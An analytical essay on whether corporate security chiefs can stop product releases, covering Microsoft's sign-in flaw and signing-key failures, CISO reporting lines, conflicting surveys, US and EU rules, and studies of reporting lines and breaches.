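Venture in Security argues that in most companies security can refuse only small things. A security team can deny engineers direct access to live systems, block a dubious browser extension or require a second proof of identity at login, because these refusals barely affect the business. When a refusal would delay an important feature, a revenue target or a partnership, product, engineering, sales and executive teams decide, and security is at best an adviser. The essay describes two exceptions. At large cryptocurrency exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance, security leaders can delay launches because a theft could destroy the company. In healthcare and finance, regulators give the security team more power, but the team often shares it with lawyers and compliance staff.

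The argument rests partly on how rarely breaches ruin companies. Venture in Security cites a running count by Adrian Sanabria, who had found fewer than 30 organizations that went out of business after a security incident. Companies fail far more often because they launch too late or build something nobody wants. Barak Engel, who runs a security firm, told Schuman that share prices usually recover fairly quickly after a breach, so chief executives conclude that security stops mattering after a few months.

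This helps explain why executives overrule security teams, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so. The company in the invented example would survive a $100 million loss, but it would still have been better off spending $2 million on a delay. Counting companies that went out of business also leaves out what customers lose. Companies do sometimes delay large launches, as Microsoft did with Windows Server 2003.

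Others doubt that a refusal at the end of a project is worth having. Bryson (2026), in *How Risk Management Helps CISOs Say Yes*, argues that a CISO who relies on approvals and exceptions loses the chance to influence a decision early. Product teams learn to expect trouble, so they look for workarounds or involve security only when the product is nearly finished. Bryson wants the CISO to offer conditions instead. For example, the CISO might let a team give an AI tool sensitive company data if the team limits the data, controls who sees the output, monitors use and names an accountable owner. Bryson works for Kudelski Security, which sells advice on managing risk this way, but the invented example supports the point that a limited launch was often cheaper than a full launch or a delay.

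Bryson's list of possible answers still includes "not yet" and "no", for risks that exceed what the company has decided to tolerate. A condition such as "yes, if the agent can't send attachments" is only a suggestion if the product executive can ignore it and launch anyway. Early influence and the power to refuse therefore work better together, and a CISO who has both should seldom need to refuse.

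The opposite complaint is that security blocks too much. An article published by ISACA describes a familiar scene in which a product team presents a launch that could raise market share by 14% within two quarters, and the project stalls when someone asks whether security has signed off. The article blames this partly on where CISOs come from, citing a survey by the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles in which only 14% of security leaders had a background in product, engineering or design. It also blames CISOs' past experience. The writer has worked with CISOs who learned that "no" is the safest answer because their companies pressed them to approve rushed launches, or left them out of decisions and blamed them after an incident. They are in the same position as the security head with the 0.2% threshold, who is blamed for every breach and gets no credit for a launch.

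The CISOs in Schuman's article who approve too much have learned the opposite lesson. A CISO who fears blame will refuse too often in a company where refusals usually stand, but in one where executives usually override them, the CISO stops refusing because it uses up goodwill and achieves nothing. The two complaints about security's power may also describe different launches in the same company. A security team could hold up dozens of minor projects that have no powerful sponsor but never stop the product that matters most to the chief executive.

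The evidence for these claims is thin. Schuman quotes individuals, ISACA's writer and Bryson draw on their work with clients, and Venture in Security gives no count of launches that went ahead over an objection. The software company Tines sponsored that issue of Venture in Security, though the argument does little to promote Tines. A company's own record of objections and overrides would be more useful if it also noted how much revenue depended on each launch.

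### Microsoft and the sign-in flaw

One well-documented dispute concerns a product that customers were already using. In 2024, ProPublica published an investigation into warnings by Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer who helped sensitive customers respond to hacks. While examining an attack in 2016, Harris began studying Active Directory Federation Services, which let employees sign in once to use nearly all their programs, whether on their employer's servers or in the cloud.

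The product confirmed each user's identity with a signed token. An intruder who had already broken into an organization's own servers could copy the private key that signed the tokens and forge one for any user, including those with the most access. The cloud service would accept the forgery as a normal sign-in, and the attack would leave little trace. Harris and a colleague later realized a forged token would also get past additional identity checks, such as a code sent by text message.

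Harris took the finding to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which determines which reported flaws the company needs to address. The center declined to act, reasoning that the attacker first had to get into the customer's own servers and that this was the "security boundary" that counted. Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time and that the center often used it to reject reports.

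Harris then went to the product's managers. He said they agreed that the problem was serious, but not that Microsoft should fix it quickly. He proposed that Microsoft tell customers to switch off the single sign-on feature until it had a permanent fix. By his account, a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers, and that the change would stop federal employees from reaching the cloud with their mandatory smart cards. The change might also hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a Pentagon contract worth billions of dollars, and would weaken its advantage over Okta, a competitor whose users had to sign in twice. Harris recalls the manager calling it "a business decision, not a technical one".

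Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian state hackers had broken into many organizations through software updates from another company, SolarWinds. The hackers used the flaw he had reported to take data from federal agencies, including the one that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years before. The New York Police Department had already done so at his suggestion.

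Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment had gone through several reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". It said it weighs disruption to customers, how easily attackers could exploit a flaw and what other protections exist. Some evidence supports this. The security company CyberArk published the same technique in 2017, and one of its researchers recalls other specialists asking what the big deal was. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that hackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by early 2021. He also testified that Microsoft had first learned of the flaw from CyberArk's publication. In 2024, a congressman asked Smith whether Harris's earlier warnings made that testimony incorrect. Smith replied that he had not read ProPublica's story, according to the outlet's follow-up report.

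Some caution about Harris's account is reasonable, since he now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. Three former colleagues remember him complaining at the time about the product group's refusal, but the details of what the manager said come from Harris alone. It is also a case that became known because it ended badly. The response center received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, and most of those it turned down presumably never led to an attack on this scale.

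The product managers' reported behavior fits the invented example well. Former employees said pay in the product groups depended on releasing new products and features that would bring in revenue. Nate Warfield, who worked in the response center, said people won promotions for launching something new in Microsoft's cloud service, not for fixing security bugs. Government agencies would bear most of the harm from a break-in.

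But a security veto would not have helped here, because the response center turned Harris down before the product managers did. Former staff say the center was always understaffed, and one says it trained them to look for reasons not to fix things. The fault was dropped at the rating step, so nobody senior had to accept the risk. ProPublica's account mentions no signed acceptance and no review date. The risk grew when CyberArk published its method in 2017 and again when researchers from Mandiant, another security company, released working tools in 2019. An exception with an expiry date would have forced someone to decide again. Instead, Harris had to keep reopening the matter himself, and he said Microsoft had nothing like an inspector general he could take it to.

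### The key that Microsoft did not retire

The second case began with a precaution that Microsoft suspended. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examines how hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board brought together government officials and outside experts to investigate major incidents. The hackers used a stolen signing key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, to forge the tokens that prove a user's identity. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it work for corporate and government accounts too. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

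Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft replaced its consumer system's keys by hand until a large cloud outage in 2021, then stopped entirely. It did not finish the automatic system meant to take over, and it had no alert to warn staff that a key was getting old. The board concluded that continued manual replacement, a finished automatic system or an alert would each have kept the 2016 key from being valid in 2023.

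The pause has the same structure as an exception that went wrong, although the board does not call it a risk acceptance. Stopping the procedure for a while after an outage may have been sensible, but the pause had no end date, no compensating control and apparently nobody whose job was to ask about it two years later. Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had stolen the key, so the theft might have happened anyway, but a working expiry date would have made the key useless to them.

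The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It based this judgment partly on protections that other cloud providers had and Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, automated key replacement where it could after hackers attacked it in 2009. The board recommended that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until it had made substantial security improvements, and that it always deal with security risks before releasing a feature. This would amount to a partial hold across the company, but Microsoft's leaders would still decide whether to impose it.

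Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, gave all employees similar advice in 2002, telling them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The board found that the company had since drifted from this. After the board's review came out, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave employees nearly the same instruction. Taken literally, it would require them to delay a launch over even a 0.1% risk, which no large software company could do for long. In practice, such an instruction is mainly a general preference for security, and whether staff act on it depends on who makes the decisions and what those people stand to lose.

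Microsoft changed both of these to some extent. It had launched its security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the board reported. When it expanded the program in May 2024, it announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against its security plans. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lists security first among three business priorities and calls security and quality "non-negotiable". *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Nadella's proposed package for 2026 was $90.6 million, about 6% less than the year before, and that weaker Xbox revenue had reduced the cash bonus. The total does not show whether a missed security target also reduced his pay, or how much the new rule costs an executive who falls short.

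Microsoft also appointed deputy CISOs, some of whom run engineering for the products they are supposed to protect. In a Microsoft interview, Igor Sakhnov describes leading engineering for the company's identity products while also serving, since April 2024, as deputy CISO for identity risks. Mark Russinovich is both chief technology officer and deputy CISO for the Azure cloud service. Someone with both roles faces the consequences of a delay and of a breach, which the invented example shows is needed. But adding the deputy CISO title changes little if the person's pay and promotion still depend mostly on launches.

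By July 2026, these deputies had formal power over risk. Microsoft's annual report describes a council of deputy CISOs that approves the company's security risk assessment and decides how much risk is appropriate and how to reduce it. The board of directors reviews cybersecurity at least quarterly. The CISO reports to the executive vice president in charge of cloud and AI, who also has products to ship. A different executive, Hayete Gallot, reports directly to Nadella. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella (2026) announced in February that Gallot would return from Google to run Microsoft's security organization, with responsibility for the security products that Microsoft sells. Charlie Bell, who had built that organization and rallied the company behind the Secure Future Initiative, moved to a role in engineering quality.

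Little public evidence yet shows whether the changes have made customers safer. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credits Microsoft with "significant effort" to improve its basic security. Joyce served on the review board and so has no obvious reason to flatter the company, but posted the comment only weeks after the board finished its work. The cybersecurity section of the 2026 annual report explains who sets the acceptable level of risk, but does not name anyone who can stop a release that exceeds it, or anyone who can overrule that decision.

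## Where do security chiefs report, and what does the law require?

Many security specialists object when a CISO reports to an executive with products to ship, as Microsoft's does. A CISO's boss can usually overrule the CISO on a launch and controls much of what the CISO needs to do the job.

### What a reporting line controls

A CISO's boss usually has a large say in the CISO's budget, pay and dismissal, and in which of the CISO's warnings reach anyone more senior.

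The budget determines how much a security team can find out. A CISO who has to let two of three reviewers go can still hold the email agent's launch, but is less likely to find a problem that justifies holding it. Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2025) covers a survey of 500 security chiefs and 100 board members. Only 29% of the security chiefs thought they had the budget to meet their security goals, compared with 41% of the board members, and 18% of the security chiefs said budget cuts had left them unable to support a business initiative.

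The boss may also filter what the board hears. Of the security chiefs Splunk surveyed, 21% said someone had pressed them not to report a compliance problem, though the published figures don't identify who. Direct access to the board offers some protection. According to Hitch Partners' *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026), 63% of CISOs at public companies and 39% at private ones report to the board every quarter. But a quarterly meeting does little to resolve a dispute over a launch that is days away unless the board has already settled who decides. The advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search found that good oversight depends less on how often CISOs report than on the depth of the discussion and on clear decision rights, according to Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026).

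Concern about pay and dismissal affects whether a CISO objects at all. Some companies give the CISO a "dotted line", a second, looser reporting relationship, to the chief executive or a board committee. The CISO can then raise an alarm without going through their boss, but that boss still writes their annual review.

### Inside or outside IT

The usual argument for moving the CISO out of the IT department is that the CIO has a conflict of interest. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor quoted in CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), says companies reward the CIO for efficiency and savings, while the CISO's job is to identify risks that often cost money to fix. He compares this to a fire marshal whose boss earns a bonus for cutting sprinklers. Zach Lewis, a university CISO, says a CIO could refuse to let the CISO take systems down for repairs because the downtime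 would hurt the CIO's bonus. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst, adds that staff notice rank, and that nobody takes a warning seriously from someone three levels below the finance chief.

Andy Ellis, a former security chief at the cloud company Akamai, argues in Fortune (2024) that the CISO should report to the chief executive and have the same rank as the heads of IT, legal and finance. Ellis says the CISO would then hear about new ventures during planning and have fewer problems to fix afterwards.

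The main argument for keeping the CISO in IT is that the people who run and fix the systems work there. According to Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026), IANS and Artico see an advantage in keeping the CISO close to the technology, which often helps security and IT work together, but also see one in moving the CISO out of IT, where security can become a concern for the whole company. Flavio Villanustre, a CISO at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, acknowledges a conflict over resources but told CSO Online that moving the CISO under the general counsel or the finance chief could backfire by weakening the link with IT.

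The two arguments can be compared using Aghion and Tirole's model, in which advice is decisive when only the subordinate understands the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CIO independently understands half of the company's launches and a CISO inside IT understands 90%. The CISO's advice then decides 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, of them. Under a chief executive who understands only 20%, a CISO who has lost touch with the engineers and understands 70% would decide 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Moving to the chief executive increases the CISO's influence as long as the CISO still understands more than about 56% of launches. But the model assumes that the boss broadly shares the CISO's aims, and the complaint about CIOs is that they often don't.

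It also matters who the new boss is. A finance chief has at least as much reason to contain costs as a CIO. A general counsel worries more about lawsuits than late launches, and might hold too many products for the same reason as the security head in the earlier example. A chief executive has to worry about both lawsuits and late launches, but is also most likely to have promised investors the launch.

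Most of this debate concerns a company's own computers. Conflicts over product releases are usually with the chief technology officer (CTO) or head of engineering, whose staff built the product. A software company that moves its CISO from under the CIO to under the CTO could therefore make conflicts over launches worse.

### How many CISOs report to the chief executive?

The widely repeated claim that 82% of CISOs report directly to the chief executive is wrong. Splunk announced that figure in January 2025, but on 21 February corrected it to say that 82% "interact directly with the CEO". It explained that the first version had also used an inapplicable figure from 2023. The correction appears in both the report and the Splunk (2025) press release, but CIO&Leader's *Splunk Report* still has the original claim, along with a supposed rise from 47% in 2023.

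The corrected figure fits surveys in which few CISOs report to the chief executive. In the IANS and Artico survey, most CISOs spoke one-to-one with the chief executive or chief operating officer quarterly or as needed, and many would presumably count as interacting directly. Only 40% met the head of products at least monthly, which is more worrying for anyone who expects the CISO to influence launches early.

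The other surveys disagree about how many CISOs report to the chief executive. Hildreth (2026), in IANS's announcement, puts the share of CISOs reporting into IT at 64%, and CSO Online puts the share reporting to the chief executive at 11%. Heidrick & Struggles' *2025 Global Chief Information Security Officer Compensation Survey* (2026) puts the share reporting to the chief executive at 42%.

| Survey | Who answered | Report to chief executive | Report to CIO or CTO |
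|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico | 662 CISOs, April to November 2025 | 11% | 64% (all IT leaders) |
| Hitch Partners, apparently private companies only | Part of a sample of 625+, 93% North American, late 2025 to early 2026 | 16% | 52% |
| Heidrick & Struggles | 371 security chiefs, summer 2025 | 42% | 30% |

Chance can't explain the gap, since samples of this size should be off by only a few percentage points. Geography might explain some of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles* describes the IANS respondents as North American, while Heidrick & Struggles surveyed people around the world and reports on the United States and Europe.

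CISOs' reporting lines vary greatly with company size. Hitch Partners found that 32% of CISOs reported to the chief executive at companies with fewer than 500 employees, but only 3% did at companies with more than 10,000. The share reporting to the CIO was 7% at the smaller companies and 47% at the larger ones. A survey with many small companies will therefore find many more CISOs reporting to the chief executive. But size alone probably doesn't explain Heidrick & Struggles' 42%, because even a sample made up entirely of Hitch Partners' smallest companies would reach only 32%.

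Seniority could matter too. In the IANS survey, CISOs with executive-level titles were much more likely to work outside IT, and at companies with revenue below $1 billion, 64% of them did. Heidrick & Struggles may reach more of these CISOs because it recruits executives, although Artico and Hitch Partners are also recruiters.

The speed of the change is another reason to doubt Heidrick & Struggles' 42% figure. The firm says the share tripled in a year, so it must have been about 14% the year before. An earlier edition, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Not always the CIO*, had 8%. If the latest rise reflected the whole profession, more than a quarter of all CISOs would have started reporting to the chief executive within a year, but IANS describes reporting lines as shifting slowly. It seems more likely that different people answered the survey or that they understood the question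 differently. The IANS and Hitch Partners figures agree much more closely with each other and are the safer guide, at least for North America.

Annual reports provide a check on surveys, whose results depend on who responds. Since 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risk. In CSO Online's *Cybersecurity trends in SEC filings* (2026), Derek Dye used AI models to identify whom the security chief reports to in the filings of 200 large companies. The most common was the CIO, in about 49 filings in 2024 and 48 in 2025.

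Dye does not label those two numbers, but they are almost certainly counts of companies, not percentages. The same article says 142 companies name a CISO and describes that as over 70%, which fits a total of 200. If so, 24% of the companies place their security chief under the CIO. More than 50 filings did not make clear who the security chief reports to, so the share among companies that do is about a third, close to Hitch Partners' 34% for public companies. The extraction was imperfect. A second check of entries on which two AI models disagreed changed between 10% and 30% of the entries, depending on the field.

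The filings have gaps because the SEC's rule requires companies to disclose who manages cybersecurity risk and how the board is informed, which they can do without naming the CISO's boss. *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview* (Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues) examined 97 filings by the largest US companies and found that 78% named a CISO among those responsible for managing the risk. All 97 described management reporting to the board or a committee, and 61% described a process for escalating certain incidents or risks. Investors can therefore learn from the filings that warnings reach the board, but they can seldom tell whether anyone has the power to stop a product.

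Software companies may differ from the average. Steve Martano of Artico says that CISOs report to the chief executive more often at product companies than in any other sector, and that elsewhere they sometimes do so only temporarily, such as after a breach. Yet Hitch Partners finds that 30% to 32% of CISOs report to the CTO or another engineering leader, which means many of them work for the person responsible for building the product.

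### Does any law let a CISO stop a release?

Two sets of rules in the United States and two in the European Union come closest to giving a CISO a general right to stop a release, but none does. They impose different duties, which people often conflate when they say that the law requires an empowered CISO.

| Rules | Appoint someone | Independence | Report upward | Withhold an unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
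| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | A CISO | Not required | At least yearly, in writing | No general duty |
| US heightened standards for large banks | A chief risk executive | Required for risk management | Direct access to the board | No general duty |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | A control function for technology risk | Required | At least yearly | No general duty, but someone independent must approve changes |
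| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No CISO required | Not required | No duty to report to the board | Yes, for the manufacturer |

New York came close to requiring more. An early draft of the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* said the CISO of a bank, insurer or other licensed company "must have adequate independence and authority". By June 2023, JD Supra reported, the proposed definition mentioned only adequate authority, including the ability to direct sufficient resources. The version adopted that November dropped the reference to authority too. It instead required the board or equivalent body to confirm that management had allocated enough resources, which returned control of the money from the CISO to the CISO's superiors.

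The Art of Service's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 §500.4* summarizes the remaining requirements. A company must designate a qualified CISO, the CISO must report in writing at least once a year, and the governing body must oversee cybersecurity and understand it well enough to do so. According to ComplianceForge, the amendment's last requirements took effect in November 2025, and the highest-ranking executive and the CISO must both sign a yearly filing that either certifies that the company materially complied or admits that it did not. The CISO has some leverage because they could refuse to certify, but the filing is made only once a year, possibly long after a disputed launch.

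The regulation gives the CISO one narrow power of refusal. Companies must generally require more than one proof of identity at login. A company that wants to use a substitute needs the CISO's written approval that it is at least as secure, and the CISO must review the substitute at least yearly. A good risk acceptance process similarly requires a signature and a review date. This power would not help if the email agent met the login rules but still obeyed hidden instructions.

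The US heightened standards are the most precise about reporting lines, although they protect the chief risk executive rather than the security chief. The OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, turned them into formal guidelines in 2014 (OCC, 2025). A chief risk executive is one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board. The board or its risk committee must approve the executive's appointment, removal and pay, and nobody who runs a business unit may oversee the risk function. These rules limit nearly all the controls a hostile boss could otherwise use against the risk executive.

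A CISO gets those protections only by working in the independent risk function. The guidelines treat technology services units as part of the business side, so a CISO who reports to the CIO would usually not qualify. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the guidelines are not regulations, though a bank that ignores them can eventually face a public enforcement order. The OCC has proposed raising the guidelines' size threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) expects would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8.

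The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires all but the smallest firms to assign technology risk to a control function with enough independence to avoid conflicts of interest. The firm's management body keeps final responsibility. A more detailed regulation under the act governs changes to computer systems, including new software. A firm must verify that each change meets its security requirements, and the people who approve the change must be independent of those who request and build it.

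Of the four rules, this one comes closest to regulating sign-off. A financial firm in the EU that built the email agent for its own staff could not let the product team approve its own work. But the approver does not have to be the CISO or anyone else in security, and the act does not stop the management body from overruling a refusal.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, including most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and, based on that assessment, may not put it on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Authorities can order an unsafe product withdrawn or recalled and fine the manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

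The act therefore requires the company to withhold an unsafe product. A CISO who can cite the act in a dispute with a product executive has a much stronger argument than one who can cite only company policy, because the chief executive can't waive a legal prohibition. It is less clear how the act applies to prompt injection, a weakness that every agent shares and nobody can fully fix. Under a strict reading, it might count as a known exploitable vulnerability. But because the requirement is tied to the risk assessment, the act probably allows an agent whose maker has limited the damage. Rules written specifically for AI models raise the separate question of who can stop a release at the companies that build the models.

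### Personal liability without matching authority

No law gives CISOs general power over releases, but US authorities have taken legal action against security chiefs personally. In October 2023, the SEC charged SolarWinds and its security chief, Tim Brown, with fraud and internal control failures. SolarWinds's software updates had spread the 2020 Russian attack, and the SEC said the company had publicly described its security as much better than its own staff believed it was. Cagigal (2024) writes in *A CISO Primer for Staying on the Right Side* that CISOs of public companies "collectively shuddered".

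In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's claims, including its theory that a law on accounting controls also covered cybersecurity. The judge let the SEC continue with its claim that a security statement on the company's website had misled investors. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court found Brown liable.

A jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, in October 2022 of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission and concealing a felony. In 2016, while the commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, hackers stole data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The judge sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation and a $50,000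 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Many reformers recommend that security chiefs report to the chief executive, as Sullivan did to Travis Kalanick at Uber. Sullivan told Kalanick about the breach, and prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. A security chief who reports to the chief executive can deliver bad news directly, but the chief executive may want to keep it quiet too.

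The authorities accused Brown of misleading investors and Sullivan of hiding a breach, but accused neither of failing to stop a release. A CISO who objects to a launch, is overruled and then describes the risk truthfully is in a very different legal position from both. These cases give CISOs a strong reason to record their objections and refuse to sign false statements, but a much weaker reason to fight the launch itself. A signed risk acceptance is useful because it shows who knew about the fault and who decided to ship.

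CISOs may still have to pay their own legal costs in a dispute over a decision they could not control. Hitch Partners reports that 36% of CISOs at private companies and 20% at public ones have neither coverage under their employer's executive liability insurance nor a promise that the employer will pay their legal costs. About 74% have no personal liability insurance. A CISO without this protection has more to lose from a public dispute with the company, and may find it safer to resign than to keep objecting.

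Some laws make people above the CISO personally responsible for security. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and transport, requires directors to approve and oversee security measures and allows countries to hold them liable for breaches of that duty. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) criticizes the British bill for leaving out an explicit duty of this kind, and points to Britain's rules for senior managers in finance, who can face action if they fail to take reasonable steps in the areas they oversee. It advises organizations to name an accountable senior person anyway. Naming the executive who can overrule the CISO improves the incentives, because that executive then shares the personal consequences of ignoring the CISO's objection. A company that names the CISO instead adds to the CISO's liability without giving them more power.

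## Do companies have fewer breaches when the security chief reports outside IT?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. Researchers have linked the CISO's reporting line to the company's income and its relations with auditors, and survey firms have compared security managers' own estimates of breach counts. The results mostly favour moving the CISO out of IT, but none shows that doing so reduces breaches.

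### More weaknesses and incidents found

The closest academic study is about internal audit, the department that checks whether a company's controls work. In *Internal Audit's Contribution to the Effectiveness of Information Security (Part 1)* (2014), Steinbart, Raschke, Gal and Dilla explain that the security team should design and run a company's protections, and internal audit should assess how well those protections work. For example, an auditor might check whether engineers who left the company can still change the email agent's code.

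The same four researchers later studied relations between internal audit and information security. *The Influence of a Good Relationship between the Internal Audit and Information* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) reports that relations were better where the CISO reported independently of IT and where senior managers gave security more support. Companies with better relations reported more weaknesses in their controls and more cases of noncompliance. They also detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents caused material harm. The abstract does not give the size of these effects.

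The reporting line therefore affects security indirectly. A CISO outside IT gets on better with the auditors, and companies where the two get on find more problems. The CISO's independence plausibly helps because auditors who criticize how IT runs its servers are also criticizing the boss of a CISO who works in IT. But management support could explain part of the pattern, since leaders who care about security may both move the CISO out of IT and pay for better monitoring. In that case, a company with indifferent leaders would gain less from the move alone.

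Many companies may also have little to gain this way. *Natural Allies* reports a 2025 survey by the IIA, the internal auditors' professional body. Of 392 respondents, 75% called the relationship between internal audit and security effective or very effective, and only 5% called it ineffective or very ineffective. However, auditors may rate their own working relationships generously.

Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, a Temple University dissertation, cites the 2018 study as showing fewer control weaknesses when the CISO reports outside IT. But Steinbart and colleagues wrote of "a positive effect on the number" of reported weaknesses, which most naturally means more of them. Either result could be good news, because the number of weaknesses a company reports depends on both how many it has and how hard it looks for them.

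### What a breach count leaves out

Breach counts have the same problem. Suppose one company has 10 intrusions in a year, detects half, and reports 5. A second company has 8, detects 90%, and reports about 7. The second company is safer and better informed, but it looks worse when the two reports are compared.

The distortion can hide large improvements. If the first company raised its detection rate to 90% and cut its intrusions from 10 to 6, its count would rise from 5 to 5.4. The count would fall only if the company cut intrusions below about 5.6.

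Counting only incidents that did harm doesn't solve this. In the next invented example, two companies each have 12 incidents, and every incident a company never finds does harm.

| | Found before harm | Found after harm | Never found | Did harm in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Second company | 5 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The second company finds more incidents of both kinds, which is the pattern in the 2018 study, and fewer incidents harm it. But a company that suffered twice as many incidents as the first and detected them no better would find 6 before harm and 8 after, showing the same pattern while being much less secure. A researcher who sees only the first two columns can't tell this company from the second.

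Moving the CISO out of IT could change how many breaches a company detects, as well as how secure it is. A CISO with a larger budget can buy better monitoring, and one who no longer works for the CIO has less reason to keep quiet about a failure in the CIO's systems. The company's breach count could therefore rise because the move improved detection and reporting.

Researchers could partly correct for this by measuring detection separately. If a company hires testers who break in 20 times and its security team notices 12, the team's detection rate is about 60%. Dividing the number of reported intrusions by 0.6 gives a rough estimate of the true number. The estimate will be too low if real intruders hide better than the testers. Researchers could also count breaches that outsiders discover, for example when stolen records turn up for sale, because discovering those depends less on the company's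 own monitoring.

### Reporting lines and operating income

Gao's dissertation includes a study of whether paying attention to security costs a company less when its CISO reports outside IT. The study uses financial performance, which avoids the detection problem because a company is much less likely to overlook its income than an intrusion. But it doesn't show whether these companies have fewer breaches.

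The study covers companies in the S&P 1500, a list of large, medium and small US public companies, from 2016 to 2020. The main regressions use 11,979 of its 12,979 quarterly observations. Gao took reporting lines from a database of executives' titles and supervisors, and measured each company's "security awareness" by counting the security-related words in executives' presentations on earnings calls. The outcome was operating income in the following quarter, on a logarithmic scale and relative to the industry's median. The regressions compare each company with itself over time and adjust for factors such as size and debt.

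The main sample excludes IT companies, which Gao tested separately. The table shows how income changed with security awareness. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which indicate how much each estimate could vary by chance.

| | Non-IT companies | IT companies |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 11,979 | 3,188 |
| Effect of awareness, all companies | −0.235 (0.107) | −0.123 (0.096) |
| Effect where the CISO reports inside IT | −1.526 (0.760) | −0.602 (1.131) |
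| Added effect where the CISO reports outside IT | +1.789 (0.901) | +0.752 (1.136) |

Among non-IT companies, income tended to fall after executives talked more about security (an estimate of −1.526). The fall disappeared where the CISO reported outside IT, which adds 1.789 to the estimate and brings it to +0.263. Gao concludes that reporting outside IT reduces the financial cost of security awareness.

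Gao almost certainly misinterprets the size of the effect. Gao says that a 1% increase in security awareness leads to 23.5% less operating income, so mentioning security slightly more often would cost a company much of its income. The range of the awareness figures suggests that they too are on a logarithmic scale. If so, a coefficient of −0.235 means that a 1% increase in awareness is associated with about 0.2% less income.

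The difference between reporting lines is also uncertain. The estimate of 1.789 barely passes the usual test of statistical significance, and the data are compatible with anything from about 0.02 to 3.6. A CISO reported outside IT in only 1.8% of the observations, or about 234 company-quarters, which is equivalent to 12 companies over the five years. A CISO reported inside IT in another 2.9%. In the remaining 95%, Gao found no CISO with either reporting line, probably because the database often left out less senior security chiefs.

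Even a solid result would not show that customers were safer. Gao suggests that a boss outside IT will steer the CISO towards safeguards that disrupt work less, and gives the example of employees who must pass several login checks to reach sensitive data. Removing some of those checks could raise income but also make a break-in easier. If customers bore most of the harm, the company's income might never reflect the mistake.

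The study is even less informative about software makers, because its IT sample is small and the estimates for those companies are imprecise. The added effect of reporting outside IT could be anywhere from about −1.5 to +3.0. That range includes both zero and the 1.789 found elsewhere, so the reporting line might matter just as much at a software company or not at all. None of the effects in the table is statistically significant for IT companies. Gao takes this to mean that the findings apply only to other industries, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that.

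### Surveys that count breaches and losses

Survey firms have compared breaches and losses more directly, but with weaker methods. Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* says companies have fewer breaches when the security chief reports to the chief executive or a board committee. At those companies, 19% of security decision-makers estimated that they had experienced three to five breaches, compared with 29% where the security chief reported into IT and 27% where they reported to another senior executive, usually a chief risk officer.

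Those percentages cover only respondents who reported three to five breaches. Forrester's article does not give the share with none, one or two, or more than five, so the first group might have had a smaller share in the three-to-five range but a larger share above it. The article also omits the number of respondents. Chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points about one time in ten if each group had 100 people, but less than one time in a hundred if each had 300.

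Company size could account for the whole gap. Hitch Partners found that CISOs at small companies were far more likely to report to the chief executive, and small companies have fewer systems to attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of small companies and 35% of large ones have three to five breaches, regardless of who the CISO reports to. If 64% of the companies in Forrester's first group are small, then 19% of that group would have three to five breaches (0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 35%). If 24% of the companies in the IT group are small, the share would be 29%. Both results match Forrester's figures, even though the reporting line has no effect in this example.

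The CISOs in Forrester's third group also work outside the IT department, yet their 27% is almost the same as the 29% for CISOs inside it. Taken at face value, the survey shows an advantage in reporting to the chief executive or the board rather than to anyone else, but almost none in simply leaving IT.

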